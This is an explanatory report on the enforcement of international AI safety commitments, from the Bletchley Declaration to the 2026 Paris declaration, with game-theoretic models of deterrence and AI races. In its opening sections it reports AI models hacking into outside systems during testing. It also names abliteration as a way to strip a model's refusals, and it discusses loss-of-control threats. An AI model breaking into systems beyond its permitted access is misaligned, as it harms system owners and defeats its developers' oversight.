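# Enforcement of international AI safety commitments: what a breach costs and what would make the cost credible

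## Which international AI safety commitments exist, and what do they say about a breach?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed public commitments on how they will develop advanced AI. Most came out of international meetings, beginning with a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The others include a European treaty, a dialogue between the United States and China, and a one-page accord between the White House and six American companies. The worries behind them range from AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that escape their developers' control. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. The business news site PYMNTS reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026.

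Most of these commitments concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A commitment here is a public undertaking by a state or company about how it will develop or use AI, whether or not it is legally binding. A breach, or noncompliance, is conduct that a commitment rules out, or a failure to do what it requires. Enforcement is everything done to make the losses from a breach outweigh the gains, from detection to the penalty. A penalty is any harm that somebody imposes because of the breach, such as a fine, a trade restriction, lost business or, in the extreme case, an attack. Verification is narrower than enforcement and covers only how parties check whether others are keeping a commitment. Two states could verify each other's conduct very well and still have no plan for responding to a violation.

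Hardly any AI safety commitment has such a plan attached.

### What enforcement requires

Before anyone faces consequences for a breach, someone has to detect the incident, attribute it to a party, judge that it was a breach, and respond. In an imaginary pact, two states each promise to keep their companies' AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) out of the other's infrastructure. An agent then gets into a power company's network.

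The power company may not notice the intrusion, just as some of the organisations that the OpenAI and Anthropic models got into in 2026 never did, according to PYMNTS. If it does notice, it has to work out whose agent it was and whether anyone sent it. Researcher Christopher LaRoche raised almost the same case in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

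Judging whether conduct breaches a commitment requires a sufficiently precise text and someone with the standing to judge. For example, the text should make clear whether an accident during a test counts, and whether it matters that a company shut its agent down within the hour. A response can come only after that judgment, and it requires a party both able and willing to impose a cost.

Verification mostly helps detect a breach and identify who committed it. It helps little when a promise is worded so loosely that no conduct clearly contradicts it, and loose wording is a common defect in existing AI commitments.

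### Binding and non-binding instruments

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, but it need not carry out the treaty's terms. General international law attaches some consequences to a breach even if the treaty specifies none. The state in breach must stop and make good the damage, and an injured state may take proportionate countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. These consequences don't apply to a declaration or joint statement, so other signatories can do little more than complain about a breach or withdraw themselves.

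A commitment can be binding without being enforceable. A binding treaty may have no inspectors, tribunal or penalties, while even a non-binding pledge could in principle have an outside auditor and a published list of who failed. The distinction matters for AI because the one binding instrument in this field is also weak on enforcement.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it that day. It enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations.

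The convention's follow-up body is a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference on how it has carried out the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Each party must also set up or designate a national body to oversee compliance. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, such as through the Conference. No article provides for a fine, a suspension of rights or a trade measure against a party in breach.

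The convention also leaves out much of what worries people about frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could therefore ratify the convention and comply with it, yet have no clear duty under it concerning a dangerous training run inside a company's own data centre.

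### Declarations and understandings between governments

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the oldest of the summit texts. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed it, including the United States and China. No later multilateral text on frontier safety described here has had the support of both. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic harm, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to address them. The declaration has no penalty clause, and a resolution to cooperate on research is hard to breach. Later summits did not steadily tighten the language. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasts Bletchley's heavy focus on safety with the later New Delhi Declaration's emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures".

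On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a firmer text, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that 22 political leaders support it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

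The Call is the only one of the non-binding texts whose signatories outline something like an enforcement body, but their outline covers only checking and convening, not how to respond to a breach. Hindustan Times adds that the Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France are not listed as signatories. The first two absences matter most, because a testing rule that excludes American and Chinese developers covers only a small part of frontier development.

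The two leading AI powers have been talking to each other separately. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* quotes a Chinese government spokesman's confirmation that presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which they did at their Beijing summit in May 2026. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they gave it a form. The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, together with a communication channel for incidents. (The Trump administration says "super intelligence" for AI in general. Elsewhere the word usually means AI far more capable than any human.)

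A channel for reporting incidents could help with attribution. One government could tell the other that the agent in its network was a runaway test and not an attack, though the other might not believe it. But the parties have not publicly settled what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, wondered whether "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would operate the channel on each side. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for exchanges on pre-release testing and human control, and for a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. As VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress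 on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out, he did not make clear whether the channel was working yet.

Neither government has publicly promised to refrain from anything under the US-China AI safety channel, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach, other than not responding when the other side uses it. Trump seemed keen to keep it that way. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up," and added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". That position makes verification awkward, since each side would have to let the other see something.

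The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention military decisions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that both sides agree that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

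Those are different commitments. A drone that picks its own target without a human decision would breach the first, but it would breach the second only if somebody counted the strike as a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved. The text would normally settle such questions, but no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, VOA reports. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower agreement, that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard. The 2026 understanding may well be sincere, but it covers far more ground and its only public basis is one official's recollection, so nobody outside the room can say what would violate it.

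### Pledges by companies

States can sign treaties, but companies build most frontier models and have made their own pledges. The Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from leading American developers in 2023, and an international set followed in 2024.

Sixteen developers accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explains how the company would keep risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Of the commitments described here, this last promise comes closest to requiring a company to stop, and a breach of it appears detectable.

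The trouble lies in who does the judging. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and each assesses its own models against them. Companies must be publicly transparent about how they carry the commitments out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. A company can therefore raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross, and whether that counts as a breach or as a routine revision is left for readers to argue about. The commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty. (Whether companies kept them is a separate matter from what they signed.)

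The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a domestic pledge signed by Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. No foreign government or Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Microsoft. It belongs among the international commitments because its signatories build most of the world's frontier models, so what they do under it affects every other country.

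The signatories describe four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks whether those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator does the same. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

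The Accord is reasonably designed to detect breaches, since an outside auditor with real access might well find that a company's monitoring was switched off. It is less clear what would happen after such a finding. The auditor reports to the board of the company it examined, and PYMNTS notes that companies need not publish the results. According to Business Standard, the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

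A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the pact's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator argues that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can show such a sentence to be false. A company could drop its external auditor without contradicting a statement about what it believes companies should do. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies undertake to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

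That reading is slightly too harsh. In the longer quotations in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a commitment, and a company that still had no external auditor after a reasonable time would be in breach of it. But the quoted passages give no deadline and no minimum standard for an audit. A company with a cursory audit could claim to comply, and no one has the job of disputing that claim.

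By law, CFIUS may accept a company's promises only if they are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. By that test, the Accord offers some verification inside each company but nothing that can be enforced from outside. Trump called it "morally binding". The negotiator's larger complaint is that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities.

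Six weeks later, governments and companies signed a joint text at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government published the same text the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026).

Accounts of who signed differ. The Dutch page lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch list deserves more weight because it comes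 from a signatory government and names the signatories in full next to the text.

Stanciuc reports that the United States did not sign the Paris declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the declaration. Nvidia and xAI signed neither. The declaration cites the September Call approvingly, and its signatories include France and Britain, which had not signed the Call.

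The declaration is longer than the Accord and firmer in places. Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment is unqualified, and an inspector could check compliance, but there is no inspector. Developers also commit, with little qualification, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

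The commitment on independent testing is worded more cautiously. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that turns an evaluator away can therefore say that the test was inappropriate, disproportionate to the risk, or beyond what the company already does. The last defence is the most damaging because it judges a company's compliance by its own existing practices.

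Other passages use weaker language. Developers "acknowledge" the risk from abliteration, a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, but promise nothing specific about it. On incident reporting, the signatories see value in strengthening existing arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments do promise secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation, which could help detect breaches.

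The strongest commitment in the declaration is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This means someone outside the company could judge a breach. But the commitment depends entirely on national law for its force. Where a country has binding rules for frontier models, as the EU does in its AI Act, which includes fines, a developer already had to comply. Where a country has none, the commitment has no effect until the country adopts some. The declaration also mentions legal responsibility for large-scale damage, but this concerns who pays after harm occurs, so a company that broke the declaration without harming anyone would face no penalty under it.

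| Instrument | Parties | Binding? | Who checks | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | Nobody | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at launch | No | Each company, with some outside input | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (opened September 2024) | States that ratify; the EU may join | Yes, once in force | Conference of the Parties, from parties' own reports; national oversight bodies | No penalty; disputes go to negotiation or other peaceful means |
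| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September 2026) | 22 political leaders | No | Nobody yet; the signatories ask UN members to explore an institution | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | US and China | No | Nobody | None |
| Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | US and China | No published text | Nobody | None known |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) | Trump and six US companies | No | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | None |
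| Paris declaration (9 November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | No | National authorities where they have standards; outside evaluators "where appropriate" | None |

### The argument over missing penalties

Critics say both of the newest pledges lack enforcement. PYMNTS notes that the Accord carries no penalties, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA made a similar complaint about the Paris text. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had no objection to the content of the statement and that such statements signal where a government stands. But he said that without enforcement and regulators to follow up, "it will never work," because it hasn't worked before.

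The best defence of texts like these is that they come before rules and make them possible. A regulator cannot fine a company for an inadequate evaluation until people agree on what an adequate one looks like, and both pledges require their signatories to work on that. The Accord provides for regular meetings on standards, and its signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In Paris the signatories pledged to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), by Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees value in the Accord even if no law ever follows. It treats the Accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves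 other questions open. A text with penalties would also probably have had fewer signatures, and perhaps none from the companies that matter most.

The strength of this defence depends on whether the texts harden over time. The record since 2023 is mixed, and looks more like drift than steady progress towards stricter commitments. Companies signed nothing at Bletchley, then promised in Seoul that they would stop at a threshold. In Paris, two and a half years on, they promised shutdown mechanisms, but Stanciuc's report notes that there are no shared risk limits, so the declaration does not fix when anyone must use them.

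Codifying the Accord would also be difficult because it would need the support of a US administration whose president has said, VOA reports, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. An international version looks even less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times on the US-China talks, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Researchers have drafted such treaties that specify violations and responses, but no government has signed one.

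## When is a threatened penalty credible?

A penalty clause in the White House Accord or the Paris declaration would not deter anyone just by being there. A government or company that is tempted to break a promise has to expect others to catch it and then to go through with the punishment. In the simplest version, a penalty deters when

p × q × C > B

Here p is the chance that others detect the breach and attribute it to the right party, and q is the chance that they then carry out the penalty. C is the violator's loss from the penalty, and B is its gain from the breach. The formula assumes that the violator keeps B even after the punishment. If the penalty also takes away the gain, as when a court makes a company delete a model, the lost value belongs in C. The formula also assumes that the violator weighs expected gains against expected losses, which a desperate or badly informed leader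 may not do.

Suppose a violator gains 10 from a breach, loses 40 if penalized, and has an even chance of being detected. If the other parties would penalize a detected breach four times in ten, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8, so the breach is worthwhile. If they would impose the same penalty six times in ten, the expected loss is 12, which exceeds the gain.

A threat is credible when its target expects the threatener to carry it out because punishing will still be the threatener's best choice after a breach. This condition is hard to meet because making a threat requires no sacrifice but carrying it out does, and by then the harm is done and punishment may not undo it.

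Treaty drafters tend to favor a bigger C because it is the one term they can set in the text. But governments may be less willing to impose a heavier penalty. Doubling the penalty to 80 raises the expected cost from 8 to 16 if q stays at 0.4, but if q drops to 0.2, the expected cost is 8 again. Most of the AI commitments signed so far specify no penalty, so there is nothing to impose for a breach apart from any harm to reputation.

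A threat also needs assurance, the promise that a party that complies will not suffer the penalty. If a government expects a rival to cut off its supply of advanced chips whether or not it complies, the threat gives it no reason to comply, however certain or painful the cut-off would be. Deterrence depends on the difference between how others treat a violator and how they treat everyone else. If a compliant party suffers the penalty anyway with probability f, through error or bad faith, the condition becomes (p × q − f) × C > B. In the example where q is 0.6, a 5 per cent chance of penalising a compliant party lowers the left side from 12 to 10, which no longer exceeds B.

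### The cost of punishing

q would be low mostly because punishment hurts the punisher too. A country that stops selling chips to a violator loses the sales, and its own companies will complain. Every other party to the agreement benefits when somebody upholds the rule, whether or not it joined in the punishment. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this the sanctioners' dilemma: all the states would be better off if someone punished the violator, but no single state has an incentive to do it.

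Enforcing a rule can hurt a state politically as well as financially. Other governments may suspect that it is really pursuing its own interests and respond, for instance by withdrawing cooperation elsewhere. Thompson models this as a game with three players: a potential violator, a powerful state that might sanction it, and a third state that represents the rest of the world and can support or oppose the sanctions. The powerful state never imposes sanctions if they would hurt it more than the breach does. If the breach hurts it more, its choice depends on how it expects the third state to react, because opposition would add political harm to the material harm of imposing sanctions.

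Suppose, with invented numbers, that the powerful state would lose 7 by ignoring the breach and 4 by imposing sanctions, plus another 5 if the third state opposed them. It would impose sanctions if the third state supported them, since it would lose 4 instead of 7, but not if the third state opposed them, since it would then lose 9. A violator that foresees the opposition can break the rule safely, however severe the agreed penalty. The powerful state may be able to prevent this by compensating the third state for its support. If supporting the sanctions would leave the third state only 2 worse off than opposing them, the powerful state could cover that 2 and lose 6 in all, which is still less than 7.

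Vague rules make it harder to win other states' support for sanctions. In Thompson's game, the third state takes a bigger political risk by backing sanctions when the law is unclear or the violator's behaviour is ambiguous, because its own public or other governments may see it as an accomplice to bullying. International institutions can lower that risk by settling what the rule means and establishing that a breach took place. A state seeking sanctions also gives some evidence of good faith by accepting an institution's procedures and the delays they bring. Thompson thinks even a weak institution can help, because governments need a common point around which to coordinate. For AI, a finding by a body that both Washington and Beijing had accepted would make it much easier for Japan or the Netherlands to join a chip embargo without appearing to take sides in a trade war.

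Thompson is more optimistic about enforcement than the word "dilemma" suggests. A very powerful state may gain enough from a rule to enforce it alone. It may also fear that one unpunished breach will lead to others and destroy an agreement it values. Punishing a breach can give it a reputation for both toughness and defending the law, and some of its citizens may demand action. He adds that no sanction is imposed when a threat works, so a short list of sanctions is poor evidence that threats do not matter.

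His argument works best where the punisher is much stronger than the violator and the breach is blatant, as it would be if a small state were caught building a secret data centre. It works less well for the United States and China, since each could make sanctions very expensive for the other. A loss-of-control incident is also unlikely to look blatant at first, since outsiders may struggle to tell a reckless test from an accident.

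### Threats that depend on future dealings

States with no court above them can still punish each other by withdrawing cooperation later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it attacks the other's. Such a bargain is sustained by the "shadow of the future", meaning how likely the two sides think further dealings are and how much they care about them.

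The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A side gets T (for temptation) if it cheats while the other cooperates, R if both cooperate, and P if both cheat, with T > R > P. (P is a payoff, not the probability p.) The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a side values a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. It is low if the side is impatient or doubts that there will be another round.

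Suppose that each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Cooperating forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d), cooperation holds if R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and this rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A side that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep its word. If the temptation, T, rises to 20 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

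Slow detection also raises the threshold for d. If a breach goes unanswered for four rounds, the cheat collects T four times. With the original payoffs, the condition becomes d⁴ ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least 0.84. A temptation of 20 combined with a four-round delay raises the threshold to about 0.97, which requires very patient governments that are confident they will still be dealing with each other far into the future.

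All of this assumes that there will be a later round in which to punish a breach. Some people expect the first developer of a sufficiently capable AI system to gain a lead that nobody can close. If they are right, a breach that secures that lead removes the later rounds, so the threat of retaliation is not credible.

Later punishment can fail to deter a breach even if the breach isn't certain to win the race. Suppose the breach has a chance w of settling the race for good, after which the winner collects 5 in every round, and otherwise the usual punishment follows. With the original payoffs, the threshold for d becomes 0.5/(1 − w). If w is 0.25, d must be at least 0.67. If w is 0.5, d must be at least 1, so no degree of patience is enough. A penalty for this kind of breach therefore has to take effect before the race is settled.

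Even in less dramatic cases, longer horizons can both help and hinder cooperation. Fearon objects to the older theory because states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and there are nearly always several deals that all of them prefer to no deal but rank differently. He therefore models cooperation as bargaining followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A longer horizon makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer.

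The payoffs above also show this. Suppose a side could get an extra 0.5 per round by delaying agreement for one round. It would lose 2 by delaying, because it would get P instead of R for that round. At d = 0.5, the better terms are worth only 0.5 in total, so the side should sign now. At d = 0.95, they are worth 9.5, so it should wait if it thinks the other side will give in. Both sides may reason this way. In talks about a limit on frontier AI, the leading country would probably want to freeze capabilities at once, and the country behind would want time to catch up first. The more permanent the freeze, the harder each would bargain over its date.

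### How much enforcement do agreements need?

One objection to the discussion so far is that states mostly keep their agreements without anyone threatening them. Chayes and Chayes (1993) defend a version of this view, known in political science as the managerial school, in *On Compliance*. They assume that states tend to comply, partly because recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty every month would take a lot of work, and officials follow established rules unless someone gives them a strong reason not to. States also choose which treaties to sign, and long negotiations within and between governments shape the terms to fit their interests.

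Chayes and Chayes argue that states often breach treaties because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or because social and economic conditions have changed in ways they could not control, rather than because they decided to cheat. The remedies for such breaches are clearer rules, technical help, better procedures for settling disputes and more openness. Chayes and Chayes regard economic and military sanctions as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect. They also think a treaty needs an acceptable overall level of compliance, which may be less than perfect.

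They argue that nobody can measure how often states comply with international agreements in general. It isn't obvious, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The claim that states tend to comply is therefore a working assumption, and so is the realist view that states break their word whenever it suits them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has usually been weak, but deny that weak enforcement is therefore enough. They compare that inference to a school board cutting orchestra rehearsals and then counting wrong notes. The orchestras make few mistakes, but perhaps only because they have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply only because they sign treaties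 that require little of them.

They propose measuring a treaty by its depth, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side answers a violation with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of endless retaliation, the harshest punishment in the game, cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

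They also find shallow treaties in the record. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They quote the economist Scott Barrett's view that the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may not have improved much on what countries would have done anyway. Their best example of deliberate cheating is the naval treaty that the great powers agreed in Washington in the 1920s, which Japan broke systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about, so both p and q in the inequality were low.

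The nuclear and conventional arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are awkward for this side too, because they cut arsenals sharply with no strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues largely discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been far from what its successor wanted anyway. That's plausible, but the dispute is hard to settle because a treaty's depth depends on what a state would have done without it, which nobody observes. Downs and colleagues admit that states' preferences in general can't be observed either.

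For AI, the managerial diagnosis fits many possible breaches of the existing texts. If two companies disagree about what counts as an adequate external audit, a clear standard would do more good than a fine. An agreement can also fail even when its members comply. Chayes and Chayes mention a whaling convention whose members kept to their quotas while whale numbers crashed, because the quotas were too high. A company that sets its own risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments could likewise keep to thresholds that are too lax. But the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold is potentially very deep, since it could mean giving up a lead worth billions of dollars. Downs and colleagues have the stronger case there, because clarifying such a promise would make a breach easier to recognise without reducing the temptation to commit one.

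Thompson thinks people have exaggerated the split between the two schools, because institutions that clarify rules and expose violations also make it easier to punish. For example, Chayes and Chayes value openness because the prospect of discovery can by itself discourage a violator, while Downs and colleagues value it mainly for the reaction that discovery provokes. Both can be right, but violators will notice if nobody reacts for long enough.

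### Harsh penalties and participation

Deep promises may need heavier penalties, but signing is voluntary, so a state or company that fears the penalty can avoid it by staying out. The most dangerous potential violators may have the most reason to do so.

Honest parties may stay out as well. In the earlier case, compliant parties run a 5 per cent risk of suffering the penalty. With p × q at 0.3 and a breach worth 10, the penalty has to exceed 10/(0.3 − 0.05) = 40 to deter cheating. If membership is worth 4 to an honest party after the cost of following the rules, it will join only if the expected loss from a mistaken penalty is less than 4, so the penalty has to stay below 4/0.05 = 80. Any penalty between 40 and 80 therefore deters cheating and keeps honest parties in. If membership is worth only 2, the upper limit falls to 40 and no penalty does both.

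Better enforcement is a far safer way to widen the range of workable penalties than a bigger fine. If the chance of detection rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a penalty of a little over 23 is enough to deter, and honest parties have no new reason to leave. Reducing the risk of mistakes from 5 per cent to 2 per cent lowers the minimum penalty to about 36 and raises the maximum to 200. The managerial school's concerns also matter here, because a vague rule, or an obligation that a party lacks the capacity to meet, increases the chance of punishing a party that tried to comply.

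The value of membership also matters, and it may depend on who else has joined. A developer gains little from a pact that slows it down while its main competitors stay outside. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration even though it has no penalties, so adding penalties without adding benefits would hardly have brought them in. Negotiators face a choice between a strict agreement with a few parties and a weak one with many. For frontier AI, whether the few leading developers sign matters more than the total number of signatures.

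### Models of an AI race

One way to keep participation voluntary is to punish only developers that promised to work safely and then didn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a system. Two developers race through about 100 steps towards a large prize. At each step, a developer can work safely, which costs extra, or unsafely, which in the main example makes it 1.5 times as fast. A developer that works unsafely risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

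With the 1.5 speed advantage, unsafe work is better for each developer and for the group if the probability of disaster is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, safe work is better for both. Between those two values, the group would do better if everyone worked safely, but unsafe developers get ahead and others copy them.

Before the race, the developers can pledge to work safely, but the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If one then works unsafely, the other can punish it by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher. A developer that refuses to pledge can race as it likes. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the successful ones.

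At low risk, developers that refuse the pledge and race openly prevail. Through the lower part of the middle zone, the developers that prevail pledge, work safely with others who have pledged, and punish cheats, who pledge safety and then race. At still higher risk, developers work safely without any pledge. Compared with punishing all unsafe work, the pledge system avoids unnecessary caution where risk is low. It also produces more safety in the middle zone when punishment is inefficient, meaning that it slows the punisher as much as the violator, but some cheats can remain under inefficient punishment.

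The result depends heavily on what the penalty does. In the main example, it cuts the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer, so a cheat starts losing while the race is still under way. This assumes away the problem that there may be no next round in which to punish the violator. A fine imposed after the race would have to be huge to have the same effect, since the final prize is 10,000 and working safely costs 1 per step.

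Two other assumptions help the winning strategy. First, developers that use it work unsafely when the other side refuses the pledge, so a refuser never races against a slow, careful rival. Second, they detect and punish every violation, which amounts to setting p and q to 1. In practice, the Seoul signatories have no agreed way to slow a company that breaks its word. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to the company's public reputation might do this, but it would have to happen fast enough to affect the race.

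The paper's warning about over-regulation has a narrower basis than its title suggests. In the model, a disaster destroys only the careless developer's own gains and harms nobody outside the race, so a race with a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as good for society. If the disaster is a pandemic or a system that nobody can shut down, the zone in which unsafe work is collectively desirable will be much smaller, if it exists at all.

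*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), by contrast, argues that a treaty on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might need very little enforcement. The paper borrows two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. It examines what follows if both assumptions are true, without defending either.

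On this argument, racing is terribly dangerous even for the leader. Rivals that expect to end up at its mercy may attack before it finishes the project. A system capable of defeating any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and racing makes escape more likely. Whoever controlled the system within the leading state could also overpower that state's democratic institutions. Each state would therefore prefer to hold back if the other did too.

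In a trust dilemma, each state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. In one illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because 10 beats 2, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better to race. But a state that expects its rival to race should also race, because 1 beats 0. The two states can therefore get stuck either holding back or racing, since neither gains by switching alone.

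This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still work. If a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability x, its expected payoff is 10x from restraint and 2x + (1 − x) from racing, so restraint is better whenever x is above one in nine. A modest amount of trust is therefore enough without any penalty, and they think inspections and the visibility of large data centres could supply it.

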